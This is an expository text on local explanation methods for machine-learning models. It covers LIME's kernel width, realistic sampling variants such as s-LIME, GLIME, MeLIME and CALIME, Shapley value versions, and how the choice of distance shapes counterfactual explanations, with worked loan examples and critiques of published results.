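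That figure probably overstates the effect of the width. For 20 independent standardised features, the two widths would be about 6.3 and 3.2, and the neighbourhoods would have 99% and 95% of the dataset's spread. Such similar neighbourhoods should give similar averages. LIME's coefficients also vary between runs because the samples are random, and a coefficient close to zero can change sign from this randomness alone. The paper doesn't report how many signs change when the width stays the same, so it is unclear how many of the reversals come from the width.

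### When the neighbourhood is too narrow

With LIME, making σ very small does not turn the average slope into the slope at the instance, although the averaging formula implies it would. A narrower kernel reduces the weights of distant samples but does not add any nearby ones.

Gaudel and colleagues demonstrated the failure with a random forest trained on a wine dataset, with LIME's binning turned off. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient in LIME's explanation was zero, because nearly all the weight lay on the instance itself and a slope can't be estimated from a single point. Widths of 0.75 and 100 both gave nonzero coefficients, but the ranking of the features differed between them. For the two instances that the paper plots, the surrogate never accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the forest's output, and its fit did not always improve as the width increased.

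The coefficients become exactly or nearly zero because LIME by default fits the surrogate with ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients. The strength of the penalty is fixed, while the errors count in proportion to the weights, so when the total weight is tiny, the fit favours a flat surrogate. For one feature, ridge regression multiplies the slope by W·v/(W·v + 1), where W is the total weight and v is the variance of the standardised feature within the neighbourhood.

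For x³ − 3x, with LIME's default of 5,000 samples, the expected slope at x = 0 is about −2.6 at a width of 0.3, and no other width gets closer to the true slope of −3. The expected slope shrinks to −1.1 at a width of 0.1 and to −0.01 at 0.02. A reader who saw only the −0.01 would conclude that the feature hardly matters, even though the output is falling steeply at that point.

The R package lime stops with an error only if every sample has a weight of exactly zero. In ordinary computer arithmetic, the kernel rounds to zero only for samples more than about 27 kernel widths away. An explanation that rests on one or two samples triggers no warning. The error message includes advice to turn on the bins or enlarge the kernel. A user who follows it gets an explanation in terms of bins rather than slopes, or an explanation of a larger neighbourhood.

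Before the coefficients shrink to zero, they become erratic. Kopper fitted 100 surrogates at each width in the test with one bend and found enormous variation below a width of 0.1. A standard measure of how many samples effectively count is the square of the total weight divided by the total of the squared weights. For an average instance with d independent standardised features, the effective fraction of the samples is:

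[1 − 1/(1 + σ²)²]^(d/2)

With three features and a width of 0.1, this is about 0.3%, or 14 of LIME's 5,000 samples. That agrees well with the point at which Kopper's coefficients became unstable. With more features, the analyst needs a wider kernel to keep even 14 samples:

| Number of features | Width that leaves 14 effective samples | Spread of the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
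| 10 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 0.82 |

Fourteen samples are far too few to estimate 100 coefficients, so the real limit is higher. In a large table, there may be no width at which LIME's neighbourhood is small but still contains enough samples to be usable.

Something similar happened when Kopper moved from simulated data to the bicycle rental records, using a random forest that predicted daily rentals as the black box. To explain the predictions for several of the days, Kopper ran LIME repeatedly at widths from almost 0 to 20, limited each explanation to three features, and counted how often each feature appeared. For a good local explanation, a plot of these counts should show a band of widths at which the same three features keep appearing, between the noise at small widths and the global features at large ones.

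One day had such a band, between 0.5 and 1, where temperature, wind speed and the weather situation appeared consistently. Another had a fairly clear one. Two others arguably had one, and at least two more had none, with the noise giving way directly to the global features. Even at large widths, the explanations differed between days. Temperature and humidity always appeared, but the third feature was wind speed for one day and season for the rest, probably because those two are about equally important to the forest overall.

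Kopper suggests using the smallest width at which the coefficients are stable. This rule worked on the simulated data. For the days without a band, it would select the global explanation, which is stable because it leaves out whatever is special about the day. Readers could not tell from the resulting bar chart that the explanation was global.

### Drawing samples at the chosen scale

Both failures arise because LIME uses σ to weight its samples but not to draw them. Gaudel and colleagues' method, s-LIME, therefore draws samples about σ away from the instance and weights them equally. For tables, it adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of σ to every feature. For images, it fades each patch partly towards black, by a random amount of up to σ, whereas LIME would black it out completely.

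In s-LIME, a smaller σ brings the samples closer to the instance without reducing their number. Gaudel and colleagues showed that if f is smooth at the instance and the user does not limit the number of features, the coefficients approach the slopes of f as σ goes to zero. For x³ − 3x at x = 0, s-LIME's slope is 3σ² − 3, so σ = 0.1 gives −2.97, close to the true slope of −3.

The comparison of the two methods used black boxes simple enough to show which features matter. Each method used the width that gave it the best average fit, measured by R². Recall is the share of the truly important features that the explanation lists as important.

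| Dataset | Black box | Recall, s-LIME | Recall, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Diabetes | Logistic regression | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Decision tree | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Diabetes | Decision tree | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The COMPAS result is striking because logistic regression is about the easiest black box to explain. Its slopes at any point are proportional to its coefficients, so a method that recovers the slopes gets a perfect score. LIME missed nearly half of the important features even at its best width. The recall figures are better evidence than the R² scores, which were 1.00 for s-LIME and 0.42 for LIME in the same case. A smooth function looks straight when the samples are close enough together, so a very small σ produces a high R² almost automatically.

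s-LIME has restrictions of its own. The black box must accept intermediate values, which rules out text and makes little sense for categories. In tables, every feature gets noise of the same size, so the user has to rescale the features first or the choice of units will decide which ones vary most.

*GLIME*, by Tan, Tian and Li, reports the same weakness in explanations of images. LIME shows or hides each patch of a photograph with equal probability, so most samples hide about half of them. With 20 patches, a width of 0.25 and a kernel of exp(−k/σ²), where k is the number of hidden patches, a sample that hides ten patches has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Hiding a single patch already reduces the weight to 10⁻⁷, and a sample has only a 2 in 100,000 chance of hiding at most one. The penalty then dominates the fit, and the ranking of the patches depends on the random draws.

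Tan and colleagues build the weights into the sampling. LIME draws a sample with probability P(z) and gives it the weight π(z). They instead draw it with a probability proportional to π(z)·P(z) and weight all samples equally. With unlimited samples and a suitably rescaled penalty, the explanation is the same. For images, this means showing each patch with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), a version they call GLIME-Binomial. Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds normally distributed noise to the features instead of hiding patches, much as s-LIME does for tables.

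Tan and colleagues illustrate the gain by explaining one photograph twice, with a different random seed and 16,384 samples each time. The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the two explanations. It is 1 if they pick out the same patches and 0 if they share none.

| Method | Overlap between the two runs | R² |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| GLIME-Binomial | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| GLIME-Gauss | 0.95 | 0.56 |

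The perfect overlap for GLIME-Binomial is somewhat suspect. At the width of 0.25 used here, the formula gives each patch about a one in nine million chance of being hidden. With 20 patches, most runs of 16,384 samples would contain only the unaltered photograph. Two such runs would agree, but they could not show which patches matter. Unless the software scales the distance differently from the formula, the result for GLIME-Gauss is more informative, because noise changes every sample.

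Tan and colleagues conclude that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster than LIME by comparing how many samples guarantee a given accuracy for each method. LIME's number contains the factor 2^(8d)·exp(8/σ²), while GLIME-Binomial's contains exp(4/σ²). These numbers are large enough to guarantee the accuracy, but LIME might need fewer samples than its bound, so the comparison doesn't prove the conclusion. At a width σ of 0.25, exp(4/σ²) is about 6 × 10²⁷, so neither guarantee is useful in practice.

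LIME's image explainer also probably does not have the problem of tiny weights at its default settings. The default width is 0.25, but LIME's documentation pairs it with the cosine distance, not a count of hidden patches. A sample that hides half the patches is at a cosine distance of 0.29 from the original photograph, so it gets a weight of about 0.5, half that of the photograph itself. The usual problem with the default distance is therefore that such samples count too much. The analysis by Tan and colleagues is right about what happens when weights become tiny, and drawing samples at the chosen scale is a sound remedy.

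### Why slopes fail for tree models

s-LIME did no better than LIME on the decision trees in the COMPAS and diabetes tests. A tree's output is constant within each box, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the edges of the boxes, where it is undefined. Gaudel and colleagues acknowledge that with a small enough σ, s-LIME returns zeros for such models. The zeros are correct and useless. They advise using a larger σ or switching to an explanation made of rules.

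A larger σ does give nonzero coefficients, but their size then depends on how σ compares with the distance to the nearest edge. The bank's 0.2 points for low debt are a step of this kind, 2,000 euros below what the refused applicant owes. If the samples have a standard deviation of σ around her, the debt coefficient is −0.2 times the height, at 8,000 euros, of the bell curve centred on her debts. With σ and the coefficients in thousands of euros, the results are:

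| σ | Debt coefficient | Income coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.00005 | 0.010 |
| 1 | −0.011 | 0.010 |
| 2 | −0.024 | 0.010 |
| 4 | −0.018 | 0.010 |
| 8 | −0.0097 | 0.010 |

Debt ranks above income when the width σ is between about 1 and 7.7, and below it otherwise. Debt's coefficient is largest when σ equals her distance from the step, which is 2. If σ is much smaller, almost no samples reach the step, and if it is much larger, the same gain of 0.2 is spread over a wider range of debts. Whatever the width, readers can't tell from the coefficient that the whole gain comes at one point.

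A random forest's predictions also change in steps, but the steps are small and numerous. A neighbourhood that spans many steps gives an average slope that describes the trend, which is why Kopper could recover a slope of −4.5 from a forest. A neighbourhood that fits inside one step gives a slope of zero. The analyst therefore has to find a width that is large compared with the steps and small compared with the bends in the overall shape, but neither size is visible from outside the black box.

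### Each instance may need its own width

The best width depends on what surrounds the instance. For another applicant, who owes 9,000 euros, the step is only 1,000 euros away, and the debt coefficient is largest, at −0.048, when the width is 1. For someone who owes 16,000 euros, the largest debt coefficient is −0.006, so income ranks first at every width.

Gaudel and colleagues saw the same variation in a deep neural network that classifies stars by how their brightness changes over time. For three stars, s-LIME's R² was highest at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, a 200-fold range. For a simple logistic regression on the same data, one width was best for all three. They also found that the width with the highest R² tended to be the one at which the explanation identified the most relevant parts of the curve, and they recommend using R² to choose the width when those parts are unknown. They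 could check this only on models whose important features are known, which are mostly simple, so there is the least evidence that it works for complex models like the star-classifying network.

Kopper is more sceptical of measures of fit, because a LIME surrogate can match the black box almost perfectly when the instance is almost the only sample with any real weight. The two positions are compatible because s-LIME always has a full set of samples at the chosen scale. Its R² therefore measures how close to linear f is over that distance, whereas LIME's R² at a tiny width may not measure anything.

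Advice on choosing a width is mixed. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend large widths for binned LIME because small ones drive the coefficients to zero. Kopper prefers the smallest stable width. The OptiLIME method automates a compromise between fit and stability for each instance. These recommendations serve different purposes. A large width suits comparing one bin with the rest of the dataset, while a small one suits questions about small changes to x.

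Choosing a separate width for every instance makes explanations harder to compare. Suppose the bank's software uses a width of 2 for an applicant who owes 10,000 euros and 0.5 for one who owes 12,000. The first sees debt at the top of her chart, while the second sees a debt coefficient near zero. They would reasonably conclude that the bank had judged them by different criteria, although it refused them both under the same rule.

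## Samples that look unlike real data

A well-chosen width keeps samples close to the instance, but they can still describe people who could not exist. This happens because LIME varies each feature independently, while many features in real data are correlated.

### How impossible samples enter the coefficients

Suppose a lender records each applicant's age and years employed. Its applicants started work at 20 on average, with a standard deviation of 2 years, and almost none started before 14. One applicant is 40 and has worked for 20 years. A sample aged 36 with 24 years of work is only 5.7 years away from her in Euclidean distance, but would have started work at 12. A 30-year-old with 10 years of work is 14.1 years away, but would have started at 20, the average age.

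For every real applicant, the lender's model adds 0.01 to the score for each year employed and ignores age. The training data contain nobody who started work before 14, so nothing in training fixes the model's output for such people. Three models could agree about all real applicants and still score the impossible ones differently. If the samples have a standard deviation of 5 years around the applicant in both features, about 20% of them are impossible, and the surrogate's coefficients per year are:

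| Model's score for impossible samples | Years employed | Age |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 below the usual rule | −0.006 | +0.016 |
| In line with the usual rule | +0.010 | 0 |
| 0.4 above the usual rule | +0.026 | −0.016 |

The calculation is similar to the one for the bank's debt threshold. Among the samples, years employed minus age follows a bell curve with a mean of −20 and a standard deviation of 7.07. The curve's height is 0.039 at −14, where the impossible samples begin. Multiplying that height by the jump of 0.4 gives the shift of 0.016.

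With the first model, a reader would conclude that a longer career lowers the score and that the lender favours older people. Neither is true of any real applicant. The only error is in how the effect is divided between the two features. Their coefficients add up to 0.010 in every row, so they correctly predict how the score changes when someone becomes a year older and works for another year.

A narrower neighbourhood can avoid the problem. The nearest impossible person is 4.2 years from the applicant, so samples from a ball of radius 4 around her would all be possible, and all three models would get the coefficients in the middle row. This works less well with many features. With d features, a point drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r lies r·U^(1/d) from the centre, where U is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With 30 features, half the samples therefore lie in the outermost 2.3% of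 the radius. If one feature determines another, as monthly income determines yearly income, changing either one alone gives an impossible sample at any radius.

*MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates a similar error on a two-dimensional spiral. Botari and colleagues trained a neural network to predict how far along the spiral a point lies, and it reached an R² of 0.999 on held-out points. At (0, 8) the spiral runs almost horizontally, so the horizontal coordinate should matter most, but LIME gave high importance to the vertical one. They attribute the error to samples that fell in the empty space between the spiral's arms.

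That may be only part of the reason. If the spiral starts at its centre, the next arm inwards crosses the vertical axis at about 1.6, where the length is 2 instead of about 32. Samples spread across both arms would make the vertical coordinate look important even if they all lay exactly on the spiral.

A model can behave differently on unrealistic samples than on real inputs, and Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a developer can create this difference deliberately.

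### Missing words and greyed-out patches

LIME samples a text by deleting random words. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIME-LLM* that a classifier trained on natural sentences gives unreliable outputs for the resulting fragments, such as "movie bad" from "The movie was bad". How much this matters depends on the black box. The film-review classifier in the MeLIME experiments only counts words, so broken word order can't affect it, but it could well affect a modern language model.

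For text, LIME uses the cosine distance, which depends on how many words two texts share. If a text has d different words, each used once, and a sample keeps k of them, the distance is:

D = 1 − √(k/d)

Deleting one word from a 20-word review gives a distance of 0.025 whether the word is "the" or "not", although deleting "not" may reverse the review's meaning. The same formula applies to a photograph with k of its d patches visible, so the distance does not depend on what the hidden patches contain.

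Tan and colleagues measured distance in pixel values instead. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, LIME's samples lay about 0.7 times the image's norm away from the original. In raw pixel values, the norm is the photograph's distance from a completely black image, so a typical sample is 70% as far from the photograph as a black image is. Blacking out half of the photograph would give nearly the same figure, because it removes about half of the squared norm, and √0.5 is 0.71. By default, LIME fills a hidden patch with the patch's average colour, which should give smaller distances, because a patch of clear sky, for example, already looks much like its average.

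Few samples are close even by the simpler measure of how many patches they hide. With 40 patches, only about one sample in 900 hides 10 or fewer.

The replacement colour also affects what the coefficients mean. Suppose f adds up the brightness x_j of every patch, multiplied by a weight a_j. If r_j is the brightness of the replacement, LIME's coefficient for a patch is:

β_j = a_j · (x_j − r_j)

A grey patch with a brightness of 0.5 and a weight of 1 gets a coefficient of +0.5 if the replacement is black (0) and −0.5 if it is white (1). A black patch replaced with black gets 0, however heavily f relies on it. Each coefficient correctly compares the patch with its replacement, but the usual picture of highlighted patches doesn't show the replacement.

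Tan and colleagues compared LIME explanations made by replacing image patches with black, white, red, blue, yellow or the average colour. Even with more than 2,000 samples, two colours disagreed about the most important patch in more than three cases out of ten (an average overlap below 0.7). Some of this disagreement may come from LIME's random sampling.

Kleinlein, Hepburn and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Based On Natural Image Statistics Improves Local Surrogate Explainers*, tried to make the samples more like real photographs. They blurred patches, added noise to them or changed their contrast instead of covering them, and replaced the cosine distance with MS-SSIM, a measure designed to match how similar two images look to people. They compared the explanation of each clean photograph with that of a distorted copy, and reported that their changes made explanations more robust.

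The comparison favours the method, because the distorted copies had the same three kinds of distortion that the method uses to make its samples. The coefficients also measure something different. If the sampler blurs a patch, the patch's coefficient measures how much the prediction depends on its fine detail, and a large object may still be recognisable when blurred.

### Prompts for language models

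Researchers have applied these methods to large language models. *TRUE* (2026) describes work that removes or replaces tokens (words or pieces of words), longer segments of context, or prompts. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) adapts LIME's ones and zeros to record which components of a prompt are present. The size of the unit determines how realistic the samples are. A prompt still reads normally without one of its four instructions, but not without every second word. However, removing whole instructions can't show which word within an instruction mattered.

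*LAMP* (2025) uses a version of LIME as a baseline for explaining a language model's classifications. It makes 50 samples of each text, deleting each word with a probability drawn from between 0.10 and 0.30, and fits an ordinary least-squares surrogate to the results. The deletion rate therefore sets the size of the neighbourhood, as a kernel width would. A 20-word text loses four words on average, so these samples stay closer to the original than samples that lose half their words. But 50 samples can't determine a separate coefficient for each word once a text has more than 49 words. LAMP's own surrogate uses the reasons that the language model generates for its answer as features, instead of single words, so "near" means similar in those reasons.

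Mihaila and colleagues explain BERT text classifiers using samples written by a larger language model. Their method, LIME-LLM, picks words to keep and asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill the gaps fluently. Half of the 20 samples are meant to keep the predicted class and half to change it. They reject the free paraphrasing used by an earlier method, LLiMe, because it changes vocabulary, syntax and tone together, and a linear surrogate can't separate their effects.

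They tested the methods on 150 texts in which people had marked the words that justify the label. The scores are AUCs, here the chance that a method ranks a marked word above an unmarked one:

| Method | How it makes samples | Sentiment | Hate speech | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Deletes words | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | Deletes words | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | Paraphrases freely | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
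| LIME-LLM | Fills chosen gaps | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME scored 0.255 on grammar, which means that it consistently ranked the marked words low. Mihaila and colleagues explain the low score by saying that broken sentences provide no signal, but a ranking without any signal would score about 0.5, and SHAP scored 0.544 with deleted words. Reversing LIME's ranking would give 0.745 for grammar and 0.664 for hate speech, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores. Something other than unrealistic text, perhaps the way the test treated positive and negative coefficients, must explain much of the gap.

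They also compared three distances for weighting the samples: shared words, similarity of meaning as measured by a second language model, and the average of the two. The paper states that the average consistently works best, but its figures show this only for hate speech. Shared words worked best for grammar, and similarity of meaning worked best for sentiment. The differences were at most 0.042, much smaller than the gaps between most of the methods.

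### Real records and learned samples

The most direct way to get realistic samples from a table is to use its rows. *DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) groups the training data into clusters, finds the cluster that contains the instance's nearest neighbour, and fits the surrogate to that cluster. The samples are real patients, but the clustering produced only two groups in each of the paper's three medical datasets, so the neighbourhood covers half of the training data on average. For the hepatitis data, which has 64 training records and 20 features, the average neighbourhood is about 32 patients.

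DLIME involves no random draws, so it gave the same explanation every time. LIME's lists of important features differed between runs by 9% to 58%, measured as one minus their overlap. The comparison used one test patient for each combination of dataset and model, and it does not show that DLIME describes the model correctly.

Shankaranarayana and Runje (2019), in *ALIME*, object that a black box may have memorised its training records, so its outputs for them may not show how it treats new people. Their method returns to random samples from a bell curve and changes the samples' weights instead. To set the weights, they measure distance between short codes produced by an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress each record into a code and reconstruct the record from it. The autoencoder does not generate the samples, although surveys often list ALIME among methods with better samples.

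The new distance can even favour impossible samples. Because age and years employed rise together, an autoencoder that compressed them into one number would keep something close to their sum. The applicant aged 40 with 20 years of work and the impossible 36-year-old with 24 years both have a sum of 60, so their codes would be identical and the impossible sample would get full weight. A code of more than one number could separate the two.

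ALIME fitted the black box better than LIME and gave steadier coefficients on three medical datasets. But explanations can be stable without realistic samples. On ImageNet, with a width of 0.25 and 1,024 samples, Tan and colleagues measured an overlap between runs of 0.80 for ALIME and 0.91 for GLIME-Gauss, which adds random noise without any step to make the samples realistic.

MeLIME does generate new samples, and offers four ways to do it:

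- It can pick real records within a chosen radius of the instance and add a little noise to them.
- For tables with many features, it can do the same after compressing the data into fewer dimensions.
- For images, it can alter the code that an autoencoder gives the instance, then turn the result back into an image.
- For text, it can swap a word for one that appears in similar contexts.

Each option assumes that the data or the trained generator represents the area around the instance well. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) add that setting up MeLIME requires domain knowledge. For one flower in the Iris dataset, the gap between the surrogate and the black box was at most 0.04 with MeLIME and about 0.12 with LIME.

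MeLIME's text results show that a learned generator can still produce phrases far from natural language. One sample replaced "the masses" with "wonderful masses" in a film review, and another began "touching movie's thesis". Both raised the predicted chance of a positive review from 0.71 to 0.82. Botari and colleagues take results like these as a reason to distrust the classifier. This finding about the model is useful, and a generator that produced only sensible sentences would not have revealed it.

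### Causal sampling

Cinquini and Guidotti (2022), in *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, give the example of a 24-year-old with a high-school education who is refused a loan. LIME's explanation attributes the refusal mostly to education, but it relies on unlikely samples, such as a 24-year-old with a doctorate. Their method, CALIME, tries to learn from the data which features cause which others. It draws new values for features without causes, such as age, and then uses them to predict the features that depend on them, such as education.

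The table compares the methods on four public datasets. Each distance is the average distance between a sample and the real record most similar to it, and R² measures the surrogate's fit.

| Dataset | Distance, LIME | Distance, CALIME | R², LIME | R², CALIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 0.188 | 0.085 | 0.657 | 0.661 |
| Red wine | 0.234 | 0.092 | 0.489 | 0.683 |
| Image segments | 0.608 | 0.487 | 0.398 | 0.453 |
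| Breast cancer | 0.340 | 0.298 | 0.650 | 0.726 |

CALIME's samples are closer to real data in every case. The R² scores are weaker evidence because each method is scored on its own samples, as in the tests of ABLE. Cinquini and Guidotti found CALIME more stable than LIME when explanations used more than four features, but when Khadka and colleagues later compared eight methods, CALIME was the least stable.

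The method also makes the strong assumptions that no unrecorded factor influences two features at once, that the dataset is not a skewed selection, and that no two features influence each other. It handles only continuous features, which excludes many loan records, and takes about ten times as long as LIME. If it gets the causes wrong, the samples will follow relationships that don't exist.

### What realism costs

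Under CALIME's rules, education can't change unless age does. This makes the samples more believable, but they can't show the effect of education alone.

Realistic samples can lead a surrogate to credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose that everyone in the lender's data on age and years employed started work at exactly 20. In realistic samples, years employed then always equals age minus 20. A surrogate with a coefficient of 0.01 on years employed fits these samples perfectly, but so does one with 0.01 on age, and so does any split between them. LIME's penalty on large coefficients would make both coefficients 0.005. A reader would wrongly conclude that the lender scores people on their age.

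With the more realistic spread of 2 years in starting age, the surrogate can separate the effects of age and years employed. But among people of the same age, years employed varies by only 2 years, compared with 5 in the independent samples, so the surrogate needs about six times as many samples to estimate the coefficient for years employed equally well.

Sampling the features independently makes their effects easy to separate, but a fifth of the samples describe impossible people. The explanation is exactly right if the model follows its usual rule for those people, but otherwise the coefficients can have the wrong sign. An analyst who sees only the coefficients can't tell which has happened.

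The same choice has divided researchers on Shapley values. The usual calculation, the interventional version, may combine the applicant's 20 years of work with an age of 25 taken from a random person. The conditional version fills in missing features only from people who match the applicant on the known ones. Suppose the average applicant is 35 with 15 years of work, everyone started at exactly 20, and the model follows its rule everywhere. The applicant, who is 40, scores 0.05 above average. The interventional version attributes all of this to years employed, while the conditional version attributes 0.025 to each feature, because knowing either one reveals the other.

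*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises the dispute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost every purpose, because the conditional version treats association as causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for risk management, because the interventional version evaluates the model at points where real data never occur and can give correlated features implausibly large scores.

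Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that neither the interventional nor the conditional version is better in general. They compared the two on credit risk and biological discovery, and a different one did better in each. Their view is more convincing than a universal rule because the two versions answer different questions. Someone checking whether the lender's model uses age needs the interventional version, which credits only features that the model uses (*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, 2026). Someone who wants to know what an applicant's age reveals about her likely score needs the conditional version.

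*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also describes a compromise that keeps the interventional calculation but allows only realistic combinations. This leaves few combinations to try when features are tightly linked. If everyone started work at exactly 20, the only realistic age for someone with 20 years of work is 40, so there is no other age to try.

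## The nearest counterfactual depends on the distance

A counterfactual explanation needs no surrogate, kernel or average over samples, and anyone can check it by running the changed input through the black box. But countless inputs usually change the prediction, and the choice of distance determines which of them the reader sees.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wrote the search as an optimisation:

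x* = argmin over x′, max over λ, of [ λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + D(x, x′) ]

The target y′ is the output the person wants, such as a passing score. The first term measures how far the model's output is from that target, and D measures how far the new input is from the old one. In practice, the software solves for x′ repeatedly, increasing λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′. Among the inputs that reach the target, the counterfactual is the one with the smallest D.

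For D, they suggested the Manhattan distance with each feature k divided by its median absolute deviation (MAD):

D(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

The MAD is the median of people's absolute differences from the median value. A few enormous incomes inflate a standard deviation or a range but hardly affect the MAD. Adding up absolute differences also tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few features, which are easier to read. Wachter and colleagues called this distance "a sensible first choice" and expected analysts to refine it for each task. Some refinement is unavoidable because the formula divides by the MAD, which is zero whenever more than half of the people share the same value, as they do for almost every yes/no feature.

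### One applicant, several nearest changes

Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for every thousand euros of income and five for every year employed, and approves anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant who earns 40,000 euros and has been employed for two years has 50 points. She could reach 60 by earning 10,000 euros more or by working for two more years. Among the lender's applicants, the MADs are 15,000 euros for income and one year for employment.

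| Distance | To 10,000 euros more | To two more years | Nearest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, unscaled | 10 | 2 | Two more years |
| Manhattan, divided by MADs | 0.67 | 2 | 10,000 euros more |
| Euclidean, unscaled | 10 | 2 | About 380 euros and 1.92 years more |
| Euclidean, divided by MADs | 0.67 | 2 | 9,000 euros and 0.2 years more |
| Number of features changed | 1 | 1 | A tie |

Under the Manhattan distance, the nearest counterfactual changes only the feature that adds the most points per unit of distance. Under the Euclidean distance, it changes both features, because squaring the differences makes two moderate changes a smaller distance than one large change.

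Dividing by the MADs stops the units from affecting the distance, but makes it depend on the other applicants. Changing income is the nearest counterfactual here because the MAD of income, in thousands, is more than five times that of years employed. If a second lender used the same rule but its applicants' years employed had a MAD of four, two more years of employment would be at a distance of 0.5 and would replace income as the advice.

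Under the model, each of the changes in the first four rows would get her the loan, but which one is smallest depends on the distance. If the lender writes that the smallest change is 10,000 euros of income, she may conclude, without justification, that income matters most to the model, or that a raise would take her less effort than two more years in work. Bordt and colleagues prefer counterfactuals because it is clear what they tell a reader, but that is clear only if the reader knows the distance. There is also no correct exchange rate between features. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) notes that their numerical scales "do not meaningfully map onto one another".

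### Three distances on one neural network

Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have to change for a student to get an average prediction. The table shows three of their five students, with GPA first and exam score second:

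| Student | Squared Euclidean, unscaled | Squared Euclidean, scaled | Manhattan, divided by MADs |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, 3.7 and 48.0 | −1.6 and 45.9 | 3.5 and 33.1 | 3.7 and 32.4 |
| White, 2.7 and 18.3 | 8.4 and 20.6 | 2.9 and 34.1 | 2.7 and 34.9 |
| Black, 3.3 and 28.0 | 5.3 and 28.9, and white | 3.4 and 33.4, and white | 3.3 and 33.5, and white |

GPAs normally run from 0 to 4, so the first distance gives impossible advice. It does so because GPAs vary by far fewer units than exam scores, which makes a change in GPA look cheap. Someone who saw only the first column would think that the prediction turned on GPA, and someone who saw only the last would think that GPA played no part. (The published formula for the scaled version divides squared differences by the standard deviation instead of its square, so that column still depends on the units.)

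The search first treated race as an ordinary number and returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4, so Wachter and colleagues ran it once for each race and kept the closer result. For both Black students in the sample, the nearest counterfactual then included being white under all three distances, which is good evidence that the network uses race. Wachter and colleagues warn against concluding that the network ignores race when a counterfactual doesn't change it. The white students' counterfactuals, for example, don't change race, although the same network produced their predictions.

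The method also treats features as independent of one another, which Wachter and colleagues defend. This assumption is reasonable when a counterfactual is used to check a file for mistakes, because a clerk who mistypes an income doesn't alter the years employed. The defence is weaker when the counterfactual is used as advice.

### Nearest points that nobody could reach

Growing Spheres, the search that Local Surrogate uses to find the boundary, relies on Euclidean distance between features scaled to the same range. Its full cost function also counts the changed features:

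c(x, e) = ‖x − e‖₂ + γ · ‖x − e‖₀

Here e is the counterfactual, the first term is the Euclidean distance, the second is the number of features that differ, and γ sets the balance between them. Laugel and colleagues' algorithm handles the two terms in turn. It first looks for the nearest point of the other class, then resets features to their original values one by one, starting with the smallest difference, as long as the point stays in the other class.

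The second step can remove features only if the first step slightly overshoots the nearest point. For the applicant with 50 points, the exact nearest point in unscaled units is 380 euros and 1.92 years away. Resetting her income would leave her with 59.6 points and a refusal, so the explanation has to keep both features. If the random search had stopped a little farther out, at 500 euros and two years, resetting her income would leave her with exactly 60 points, enough for approval, and the explanation would mention only her employment. Laugel acknowledges in the thesis that short explanations depend on this error. On the half-moons dataset, the algorithm could shorten only 2 of 32 explanations. On a housing dataset, drawing more samples tended to reduce the number of features it could remove, so the length of an explanation depends partly on the sampling budget.

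The nearest point may also be unlike anything in the data. When Laugel applied Growing Spheres to images of handwritten eights and nines, the counterfactuals were noisy copies of the original digit, with altered pixels all over the picture. A person would have turned one digit into the other by opening or closing the lower loop. Laugel accepts such results because the aim is to explain the classifier, "not the reality it is approximating". A developer can learn from them that stray grey pixels can change the class, but a loan applicant would have no use for an equivalent explanation.

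Searching farther away does not solve the problem by itself. In *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) measured the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified example of its class, then divided it by that example's distance from its own nearest neighbour. For one iris flower, this ratio was 0.82 with Growing Spheres and 12.98 with HCLS, which looks for the most confident prediction within a set distance.

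A Euclidean ball extends equally far in every direction, so the search can make a person younger as easily as older. *FACE* (Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues, 2019) gives the examples of a customer who is told he would have got the loan if he were ten years younger, and a life insurance applicant with a severe disability who is advised to do more sports. An analyst can lock age but must still decide how to compare the remaining features. Categorical features raise the same difficulty as in Gower's distance, and Laugel restricts the thesis experiments to numerical features.

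### Unjustified counterfactuals

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) measured how often regions without supporting training data lie near an instance. They call a counterfactual justified if a path within its predicted class connects it to a correctly classified training example, and unjustified otherwise.

Software can't check every point on a path, so the test replaces the path with a chain of points that all have the same predicted class, each within a small distance ε of the next. It runs as follows:

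1. Find the training example nearest to x that the model correctly places in another class. Its distance from x becomes the radius of a ball around x.
2. Fill the ball with random points and keep those that f places in that other class.
3. Join points within ε of each other into groups. The group that includes the training example is justified.
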